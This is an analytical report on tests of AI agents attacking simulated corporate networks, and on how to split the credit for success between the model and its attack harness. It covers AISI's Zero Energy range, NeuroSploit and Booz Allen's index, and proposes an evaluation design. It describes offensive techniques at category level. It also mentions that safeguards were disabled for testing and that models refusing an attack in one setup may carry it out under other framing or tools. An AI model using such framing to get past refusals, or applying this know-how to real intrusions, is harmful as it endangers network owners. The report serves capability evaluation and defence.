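AISI tested newer models on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders did not plant a route to compromise, so they did not know in advance whether or how an attacker could succeed.

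Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Active Directory systems, for corporate, management and research computers. They had endpoint protection, and their internal traffic was encrypted or signed. The agents started on a Kali Linux machine with no account in the network. To succeed, they had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator.

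Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones, with exact 95 per cent intervals calculated from the counts.

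| Model | Range | Complete successes | Range of true success rates consistent with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Equifax simulation | 2 of 5 | 5–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
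| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap so much that the improvement on The Last Ones could be chance. The results on Zero Energy are much firmer, and they are harder to attribute to memory of a famous flaw because the range was new and the agents had no internet access. According to Help Net Security, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is the best evidence so far that a model can produce some of what a toolkit would otherwise supply.

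Every completed run by the Astra models succeeded, so a toolkit could only have saved time or money. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success, so the newer model had already cut both time and cost by more than half. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.

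An abstraction layer might even have hindered a model on Zero Energy, because nobody had a method to build into it, and a model limited to the layer's predefined actions could not have run the experiments that led to success. A record of machines and credentials would be more likely to help, since it doesn't depend on knowing the route. GPT-5.6 Sol would be the most informative model to test with a toolkit, because it failed every attempt and so has room to improve.

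AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports, and expects better scaffolding or larger budgets to improve them. But a fault in the range made the task easier by letting the agents reach internal systems from the start, when AISI had meant them to break in from outside first. The results are therefore a lower bound for an attacker who already has some internal access. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

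Other conditions favoured the agents too. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

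### The argument for simpler harnesses

Happe and Cito, who built the small harness Cochise, argue that simpler harnesses with more capable models have progressively replaced the elaborate early ones in research on AI penetration testing. They ask whether purpose-built security harnesses are a permanent need or only a response to weak models, and they expect the necessary scaffolding to shrink as models improve. If they are right, the next model may make most of an elaborate harness unnecessary, even if a research group worked on it for a year.

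They cite Anthropic's January results in support, but those rest on two successes in five attempts. AISI's later results support the same view more strongly. The differences between agent designs also narrowed somewhat when Deng and colleagues moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Still, models improved while harnesses became simpler, so this history can't show that the simpler harness was enough for the same result. Measuring a harness by its length can also mislead. Happe and Cito count 1,822 lines in the core of PentestGPT, about three times as many as in Cochise, but they note that this leaves out the code of Claude Code, which PentestGPT runs on. Claude Code already handles files, commands and long conversations, so some of the harness that researchers once wrote themselves may just have moved into a commercial product.

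Happe and Cito also write that the offensive ability Cochise exposes comes from the models rather than from their program. This is hard to accept in full, because in their own pilot runs Cochise got much further on GOAD than the more minimal mini-SWE-agent. A later model might manage with either.

Happe and Cito see several lasting uses for a harness, starting with helping smaller models. Organisations that can't send private data to an outside company may want to run an open model on their own machines, and such models are usually weaker. An abstraction layer could remain valuable to them long after the best models stop needing one. The same would apply to attackers who want a cheap model that no provider can monitor.

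Cost matters even among commercial models. With Cochise, Gemini 3 Flash captured about 16 accounts an hour, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Flash cost 11 cents per account, compared with 74 cents for Opus, and captured all three domains just as often. If a harness makes a cheap model good enough, someone who could afford the better model may still prefer the cheap one.

The other uses apply to strong models too. In Cochise, each task has a stated goal and a label from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and the log records the tokens used by each part of the program, so researchers can see what share of the tokens went to revising the plan or recovering from failed commands. A common interface also lets them swap one company's model for another's and compare the runs.

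A harness can also make tests safer. Every command passes through it, so it can record the command, block it, or hold it until a person approves it. Cochise runs on a separate machine from the one where the agent runs commands, which prevents the agent from changing its own instructions or deleting its logs. These safeguards probably matter more as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage if it leaves the test network.

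### A new model in a new harness

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, September 2026) compared two versions of PentestGPT that differed in both model and harness, which makes it hard to tell which of the two accounts for any difference in results. The older version used Kimi K2.5, an open model hosted on university computers, and a person ran the commands it proposed and returned the output without giving advice. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran by itself, with a supervisor that chose tasks, an executor that carried them out and a database that stored the findings.

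The targets were three public practice machines, so the study tested break-ins and privilege escalation on single machines rather than movement through a network. Both systems solved the easiest machine every time. On the other two, Bob and Tr0ll, the older system did not finish. It completed 7 of 14 subtasks on Bob in its only trial, and on Tr0ll it completed 9 of 14 in one trial and 7 of 14 in the other. The newer system finished both machines in all three trials.

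It would be natural to credit Opus 4.8 with the improvement, or the new design, but the study tested only two of the four possible pairings. For Bob, the results are:

| Model | Older PentestGPT | Newer PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 7 of 14 | No trial |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No trial | 14 of 14 |

If Opus would also have completed 14 subtasks in the older version, and Kimi only 7 in the newer one, the model would explain the whole gain. If Opus would have completed 7 in the older version and Kimi 14 in the newer one, the harness would explain it. If both would have completed 7, the gain would require both the new model and the new harness. The published results fit all three possibilities equally well. Testing the two missing combinations would still not separate the effects of autonomy, memory and the division into supervisor and executor, because these changed along with the harness.

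Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but don't name a cause. They also warn that all three machines have public walkthroughs, which either model may have seen in training. Their firmest finding is that an open model with no provider to refuse its requests could get about halfway through attacks that it never finished.

They did isolate one component, an extra memory that reminded the agent which parts of the target it had already examined. It produced no additional successes in either system. In the older one, tested only on the easiest machine, it nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds. In the newer one, the agent never repeated a task because it had forgotten doing it, so the memory had no such mistakes to prevent. Deng and colleagues had found that memory helped on GOAD, where attacks are longer and cross several machines. The two results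 are compatible because a tool can improve the outcome only if it prevents a mistake the model would otherwise have made.

To test a longer attack, Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer system three times on a harder machine, Enigma, using the more recent Claude Opus 5 without the extra memory. The agent used all 60 decisions allowed in each run without gaining a foothold. It kept breaking its investigation of the same two exposed services into smaller questions, and in two of the runs the final record contained no attempt to exploit anything. The agent had kept its earlier findings, and Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning, rather than memory, held it back.

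The harness may have contributed to this, because its supervisor could add only one task at a time and had to sort every task into a fixed set of types. Agents in AISI's simple loop completed much longer attacks, though with other models and other targets. Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through one framework, which would show how much the model matters. Running Opus 5 on Enigma from a plain shell, with the same token budget, would show whether the framework helped or hindered it.

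## Dividing the credit between model and tooling

Lovelace and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the harness caused their newer system's success, because they had tested only two of the four possible pairings. Two other studies from autumn 2026 claim that a harness can matter as much as the model, or more. Booz Allen's claim relies on a test for which its original report gives no score. A study of the attack harness NeuroSploit covers all four pairings for several models, so readers can calculate how much the model and the harness each contributed.

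### A missing score in Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, published on 2 September 2026, scores 18 American and Chinese models that worked without a tool menu. Each score is the average of two halves. In the vulnerability half, the model searches compiled programs for flaws without the source code. In the intrusion half, it attacks an Active Directory network, once with a stolen credential and once without. It scores higher the further it gets through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the domain.

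The evaluators checked the intrusion scores against network traffic, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors, so falsely claiming success didn't raise a model's score. The third stage, called foothold, includes persistence, but Booz Allen doesn't describe restarting a machine or changing a password to test it, so an open session may have been enough to pass.

In the first edition of the index, Booz Allen credited only Claude Mythos with completing the whole attack. The model took administrator control in every attempt with a stolen credential and also succeeded without one. Booz Allen lists three other models as reaching the last stage. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, infers that a model must take the domain reliably to get full marks.

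| Test | Vulnerability half | Intrusion half | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, no harness | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no harness | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| A Claude Sonnet model with a harness | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Booz Allen also reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when it worked with an attack harness. The original report gives no score for this test and doesn't identify the version of Sonnet, the harness or the number of runs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and describes the result as "a gap of 67 points closed by plumbing", but 67 points is the difference between Mythos and Sonnet 5 when neither had a harness. To calculate how much the harness added, readers would need Booz Allen to publish Sonnet's score with it, for comparison with the same model's score without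 it.

More than half of the 67-point gap comes from the vulnerability half of the index, where the two models are 74 points apart, compared with 59 on the intrusion half. Booz Allen discusses the harness mainly as a way to keep an attack going, so it may not have affected the search for flaws. If the harness raised Sonnet 5 to Mythos's 86 on the intrusion half but left its vulnerability score at 0, Sonnet 5's index would be 43. It would then rank fourth, still far below Mythos's 80.

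The contents of the harness also matter. Booz Allen writes that most models stalled just short of a full takeover, and that fairly simple software closed this gap for less capable ones. But Sonnet 5 got no further than the second stage, so if it was the model in the test, the agent had five more stages to complete. The harness could have supplied anything from a better memory to a scripted attack. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model being more willing to attack, as in the HexStrike test. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setup but carry it out when given cyber tools or a different framing.

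Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the claim. Along with the index, it announced Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by autonomous AI, which has a larger market if cheap models become dangerous with the right software (Booz Allen, 2026). The claim may still be correct, and it fits the view that risk should be assessed for the whole system. But it is a single sentence without a score, which is weak evidence of how much a harness adds. Sanabria points out that the index also leaves out costs, which would help show whether Sonnet with a harness is a cheaper way to attack than Mythos alone.

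Sanabria reports that GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos at the top in a second round of tests less than a week later. Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models in its 28 October update and counted three that had reached what it calls the autonomous frontier capability. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, gaining full administrative control of the network in every attempt, both with and without a stolen credential. The models again worked without a tool menu, and the company mentions no test with a harness in its account of the results.

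### NeuroSploit with and without the harness

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, by the independent researcher dos Santos (2026), reports the paired test that Booz Allen did not publish. Dos Santos built NeuroSploit, which gives a model written guides to particular attacks. For Active Directory, it has 22 guides to individual tasks and seven playbooks that link several techniques into a complete attack route. Each guide sets out the method, the decisions to make and the tool commands to expect.

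The harness also organises the attack. After a first survey of the network, it selects the guides that match what the agent has found. If a step fails, it moves the agent to another route so it doesn't keep repeating the same attempt. It accepts a finding only with raw tool output as evidence, and a different model votes on whether the finding is correct. It also blocks some dangerous actions, such as scanning machines outside the agreed targets.

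The study tested nine models with NeuroSploit on GOAD. Three of them, all versions of Claude Opus, also worked directly from a shell on Kali Linux. In both conditions, agents had the same tools and started with an ordinary user's account, but those working from the shell also received a description of the network. Each condition had three runs of up to eight hours, and the published figures are medians.

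The main measure is how many of 14 categories of attack technique the agent could demonstrate. An incomplete attempt seems to count as half, since the reported 96.4 per cent equals 13.5 of 14. The study also measures how many stages of the seven playbook routes the agent completed and what share of its reported findings were correct.

| Model and condition | Techniques covered | Route stages completed | Correct findings | Tokens (millions) |
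|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, shell | 21.4% | 8.6% | 52.9% | 30.7 |
| Opus 4.6, NeuroSploit | 96.4% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 20.8 |
| Opus 4.7, shell | 39.3% | 14.3% | 60.9% | 28.2 |
| Opus 4.7, NeuroSploit | 100% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 16.4 |
| Opus 4.8, shell | 53.6% | 25.0% | 72.0% | 25.6 |
| Opus 4.8, NeuroSploit | 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 13.9 |

Token use can't explain the harness's advantage, because agents in the shell used about 50 to 80 per cent more tokens. Chance is also unlikely to explain gaps this large. If all three harness runs beat all three shell runs, the probability of that by luck would be 1 in 20 for one model and 1 in 8,000 for all three models together. The medians don't show whether this happened, but the harness very probably made a large difference on this test.

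The study classifies two of the 14 techniques as lateral movement: logging in to another machine with a stolen password hash or ticket, and moving between linked database servers. With the NeuroSploit harness, all three Opus models demonstrated both. From the shell, Opus 4.8 demonstrated the login and made an incomplete attempt on the databases, Opus 4.7 made incomplete attempts at both, and Opus 4.6 demonstrated neither. The study counts an incomplete attempt as half a technique, so the harness added half a technique for Opus 4.8, one for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.6.

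The study provides no evidence that the harness helps an agent keep access. One of the 14 techniques is persistence detection, in which the agent looks for persistence mechanisms and reports them, but NeuroSploit never installs one.

### Playbooks for the techniques in the test

The harness had an advantage because its guides and playbooks cover the techniques in the test. The study scores seven routes, one for each playbook, so an agent that took over a domain by another route might earn little credit on that measure. A toolkit that already contains much of the solution makes a high score easier to reach, and in this study the same person built the toolkit and ran the test.

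Agents in the shell most often failed by skipping an available technique. None of them tried to exploit Active Directory's certificate service, abuse the trust between separate groups of domains, or look for persistence mechanisms. NeuroSploit had a guide to each. The shell agents' instructions were to "enumerate, attack, and escalate privileges" throughout the network, with no list of the techniques that would count. Listing the 14 categories might have closed part of the gap without any harness, but the study didn't test this.

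Written instructions to verify findings before reporting them did not measurably improve the precision of agents in the shell. The harness's checks do seem to have prevented many false claims, but a second model voted on the harness's findings, so the "Opus 4.6 with NeuroSploit" result for correct findings isn't due to Opus 4.6 alone. These checks also can't explain why the harness led agents to try more techniques.

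High coverage is useful to a penetration tester, who wants to find every weakness, but an intruder may need only one route. Opus 4.7 covered 39.3 per cent of the techniques from the shell. With Cochise, which has no playbooks for particular attacks, the same model captured all three GOAD domains in three of Happe and Cito's five runs. The tests differ in their instructions and harnesses, so their results don't conflict. A model that covers 39 per cent of the techniques may still be able to take over the whole network, so the 61 percentage points that NeuroSploit added don't show how much more dangerous the model became.

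Deng and colleagues' tool layer did not increase the number of hosts captured on GOAD, while NeuroSploit greatly increased coverage. The choice of measure and tools may also explain this difference. Deng and colleagues counted captured hosts, and their layer mainly improved how the agent used its tools. Dos Santos counted techniques, and NeuroSploit supplied complete attack routes.

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The marks for individual techniques add up to 8.5 for Opus 4.8 in the shell and 3.5 for Opus 4.6, but the published percentages correspond to 7.5 and 3. The method description implies nine runs in the shell, while the failure analysis counts 27. The study credits Opus 4.7 with all 14 techniques with the harness, but elsewhere lists one of them, group policy abuse, among the flaws the model missed. Using the marks instead of the published percentages would reduce the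 harness's gain by about 7 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 4 for Opus 4.6. The main result would still hold, but the exact values need independent replication.

### Adding the harness first or the model first

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were each tested with both harnesses, so the results can be compared by model and by harness. The table shows the percentage of techniques covered and the gains in percentage points.

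| | Shell | NeuroSploit | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21.4 | 96.4 | 75.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 46.4 |
| Gain from newer model | 32.2 | 3.6 | |

Going from Opus 4.6 in the shell to Opus 4.8 with the NeuroSploit harness adds 78.6 points. Adding the harness first gains 75.0 points, and then switching to the newer model gains the remaining 3.6. Switching models first gains 32.2 points, and then adding the harness gains 46.4. Both calculations are correct, so the newer model's share of the improvement is about 5% or 41%, depending on the order.

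The **Shapley value**, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. With only two parts, it is the average of each part's two possible gains:

harness's credit = ½ × (75.0 + 46.4) = 60.7

model's credit = ½ × (32.2 + 3.6) = 17.9

The two credits add up to the full 78.6 points, and the harness gets about 77 per cent of them. Its share would be about 74 per cent using the marks for individual techniques instead of the published percentages, so the inconsistency between them makes little difference here. The calculation excludes the first 21.4 points, which Opus 4.6 earned in the shell with help from Kali's tools and the description of the network.

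The calculation can also clarify Booz Allen's claim. Suppose its harness raised Sonnet 5's score on the intrusion half from 27 to exactly 86, the score Mythos achieved without it. Adding the harness to Sonnet 5 would then gain 59 points, the same as replacing Sonnet 5 with Mythos, and the Shapley value would divide the credit equally regardless of how Mythos would score with the harness. "As much as the model" would then be accurate, but only for that pair of models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53, so replacing Sonnet 5 with Sol would add only 26 points in the shell, and the same harness would look much more important.

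### What the average hides

The harness and the newer model together add less than the sum of their separate gains. The difference is called the interaction:

interaction = 78.6 − (75.0 + 32.2) = −28.6

The Shapley value splits this shortfall equally between the harness and the model, subtracting 14.3 points from each one's separate gain. This leaves the harness with 60.7 of its 75.0 points and the model with 17.9 of its 32.2. The final credits don't reveal that the two gains overlap.

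*CO-GRAFT* (2026), a study of search agents, measured the gain from training each of four roles within an agent. In the Llama-based version, training the reasoning role added only 0.1 points by itself, but its Shapley value was 10.3 because it helped when other roles had been trained too. In the Qwen-based version, training the same role added 18.8 points by itself and had a Shapley value of 20.6. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could conclude that training the reasoning role was useful by itself in both versions. Evaluators of attack tools should therefore publish the result for every combination of components, with the Shapley value as a summary at most.

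In the NeuroSploit study, the negative interaction could mean that the newer model had learned to do some of the harness's work. But coverage also can't exceed 100 per cent. If the separate gains from the newer model and the harness had added up, Opus 4.8 with the harness would have covered 128.6 per cent of the techniques, so the limit alone is enough to produce the observed interaction of −28.6 points. The test can't show whether the harness would have helped Opus 4.8 as much as Opus 4.6 if there had been more techniques left to find.

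Measured by the share of missed techniques it eliminated, however, the harness helped the newer model slightly more. NeuroSploit reduced Opus 4.6's misses from 11 to 0.5, or by about 95 per cent, and Opus 4.8's from 6.5 to zero. An evaluator who concludes that better models need the harness less should check whether that holds on a harder test.

The ceiling also weakens the study's claim that performance depends mainly on the harness. With NeuroSploit, all nine models covered between 96.4 and 100 per cent of the techniques, a difference of half a technique. That could mean that the choice of model hardly matters, or that the test is too easy to distinguish these models once they have the playbooks. The models differed clearly on other measures. With the harness, GPT-6 Astra took 118 minutes to compromise all three domains and Opus 4.6 took 182. Astra wrote a correctly formed command at the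 first attempt 97 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 64 per cent of the time.

### Shares that depend on the comparison

The harness's share changes with the models in the comparison, even within this study.

| Models compared | Harness's credit | Newer model's credit | Harness's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 67.9 points | 10.7 points | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 53.6 points | 7.1 points | 88% |
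| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 60.7 points | 17.9 points | 77% |

The newer model gets more credit when the two models are further apart. Suppose Opus 4.8 were compared with a very weak model that covered nothing from the shell and 20 per cent with NeuroSploit. Opus 4.8 would get 66.8 points of credit and NeuroSploit 33.2. NeuroSploit's share would fall from 77 to 33 per cent, even though the software and the network would be the same.

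No starting point is neutral, because an agent can't run without something in the model's place. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains that Shapley credit depends on what replaces the missing part. It suggests replacing a specialist model with a weaker one of the same type, so that the credit measures what the specialist adds to basic skill. A developer deciding whether to release a model could use the best model already available to attackers as the replacement, or a scripted planner such as Caldera's. A company choosing between two models could compare those two.

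The split also depends on the tools. NeuroSploit's credit is for the whole package, including its guides, routes, checks and votes from other models. If the shell agents had received the guides as text, the starting scores might have been higher and the harness's share smaller. A change elsewhere in the system can also redistribute the credit. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) calculated Shapley values for models of different sizes that worked as a team. With a shared memory, the largest model's value fell, while the smaller models' values generally rose.

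GOAD unusually favours a harness with playbooks because it is public and full of known weaknesses. On a network with no planted route, such as AISI's Zero Energy, a harness using the same playbooks might find nothing to exploit. The 77 per cent therefore applies to two versions of Claude Opus, one version of NeuroSploit and one lab, and isn't an estimate of how much tooling contributes to AI attackers' capabilities in general.

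### Crossing models with tools

A sound comparison would test every model with every set of tools. Removing one component from one agent takes fewer tests, but can give misleading results when components affect one another. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in agents outside cybersecurity and found that the components could interfere with one another. The pattern reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, so a component that looks useless with one model may be useful with another.

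Evaluators could find out what a C2 framework adds by comparing five setups, each built on the same Kali shell with a simple memory.

| Setup | What it adds to the shell |
|---|---|
| Plain shell | Nothing |
| Shell with playbooks as text | Knowledge of attacks |
| Harness without playbooks | Planning, record-keeping and checks |
| Harness with playbooks | Both of the above |
| Shell with a C2 framework | Implants, sessions and a list of compromised machines |

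The first four setups would have answered the main question about NeuroSploit. Most of the gain would come from the knowledge of Active Directory written into the playbooks if the shell with playbooks scored almost as well as the full harness, and from planning and checks if the harness without playbooks did. The fifth setup would give the first direct estimate of a C2 framework's effect if evaluators score captured machines and interrupt the agent's sessions to test persistence. A sixth setup could add a typed interface to the framework.

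Three models would be a reasonable minimum: a strong current one, an older one and a small open one that attackers could run themselves. A scripted planner could serve as a baseline in place of the model in setups that allow it.

If the playbooks prove important, *SkillShapley* (2026) suggests a way to find out which parts of them matter. It removed steps from written instructions in many combinations and calculated a Shapley value for each step. Removing the highest-valued steps reduced performance fastest. Evaluators could use the same method to see whether a playbook helps mainly by naming the weakness, specifying the route or supplying the correct command.

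### Keeping the rest of the test equal

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, more spending, limits on what an agent may do and more chances to repair errors can all affect whether an agent succeeds. Researchers comparing agents should therefore report which kind of support they changed and what resources each agent used. The NeuroSploit study changed the guidance, the limits and the chances for repair all at once.

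The attacker's machine should have the same software in every setup, except for the tool under test. The agent should start from the same account, with the same information about the network and the same goal. If the harness's instructions name lateral movement as an objective, the shell agent's instructions should name it too. The evaluators should use a version of each model that rarely refuses, and record any remaining refusals.

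Every setup needs the same generous limits on tokens, time and money. NeuroSploit runs with Opus 4.8 used 13.9 million tokens and shell runs used 25.6 million. A limit of 15 million would have stopped most shell runs early and made the harness look better than it was. Reporting results at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would reveal such an effect.

The same judge must score all the setups. A harness with its own checks will report fewer false successes, which is useful, but those checks shouldn't decide its score. Booz Allen's use of network and security logs is a good example because the logs don't depend on the agent's account or on the harness. For a C2 framework, the evaluators should confirm control on the target machines as well as in the framework's own list.

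The choice of network is probably the hardest part. The best combination should sometimes fail on it, and the weakest should sometimes succeed. The tools' designers should not have seen it. The evaluators could also build several versions of the network, some with weaknesses the playbooks cover and some with weaknesses they don't. If a toolkit adds 50 points on the first kind and 5 on the second, it mainly supplies known solutions. If it adds 30 on both, its planning or record-keeping probably helps more generally.

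### How many runs are enough

With a small number of runs, evaluators can detect only a very large effect. Suppose a model takes control of the target domain in 30 per cent of runs from the shell and 70 per cent with a toolkit. The evaluators would need about 24 runs under each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the true rates were 40 and 60 per cent, they would need about 97 under each.

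Most current tests use far fewer runs. For The Last Ones, AISI typically used 5 to 15 runs for each model and token budget. Testing whether a toolkit helps an older model more than a newer one requires comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting an effect of the same size then takes about twice as many runs for each of the four combinations of model and tooling.

The cost is substantial but not prohibitive. On GOAD, a run with Opus 4.8 cost about $112 with NeuroSploit and $149 from the shell. At those prices, 24 runs of each would cost about $6,300 in total, and 97 of each about $25,000. Testing three models in five setups, with 24 runs per combination, would take 360 runs and cost roughly $40,000 to $54,000, plus the cost of building and resetting the networks. Smaller models would cost less, and a harder network would cost more. Evaluators can get more information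 from each run by counting captured machines as well as complete successes.

### Publishing the parts of a result

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a set of software engineering tasks in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. Readers who weren't told the harness might rate the same model almost 10 points higher or lower, depending on which score they saw.

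For attack tests, evaluators should publish results from both the shell and the toolkit, with the number of runs, the spread across runs and the cost. They should also mark any combination of model and tooling for which they have no result. If Booz Allen had published Sonnet's score without a harness alongside its score with one, readers could have calculated the gain. A Mythos score with the harness would have shown whether the best model needed it.

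The evaluators also need to report which exploits and attack routes the tooling contained, when its designers last updated it, and whether the designers had seen the target or written the playbooks with the scored techniques in mind. They can do this by category, without publishing the playbooks, to avoid giving attackers a working toolkit. For NeuroSploit, a table of the 14 techniques beside the guides that cover them would show how much of the test the harness had been built to pass.
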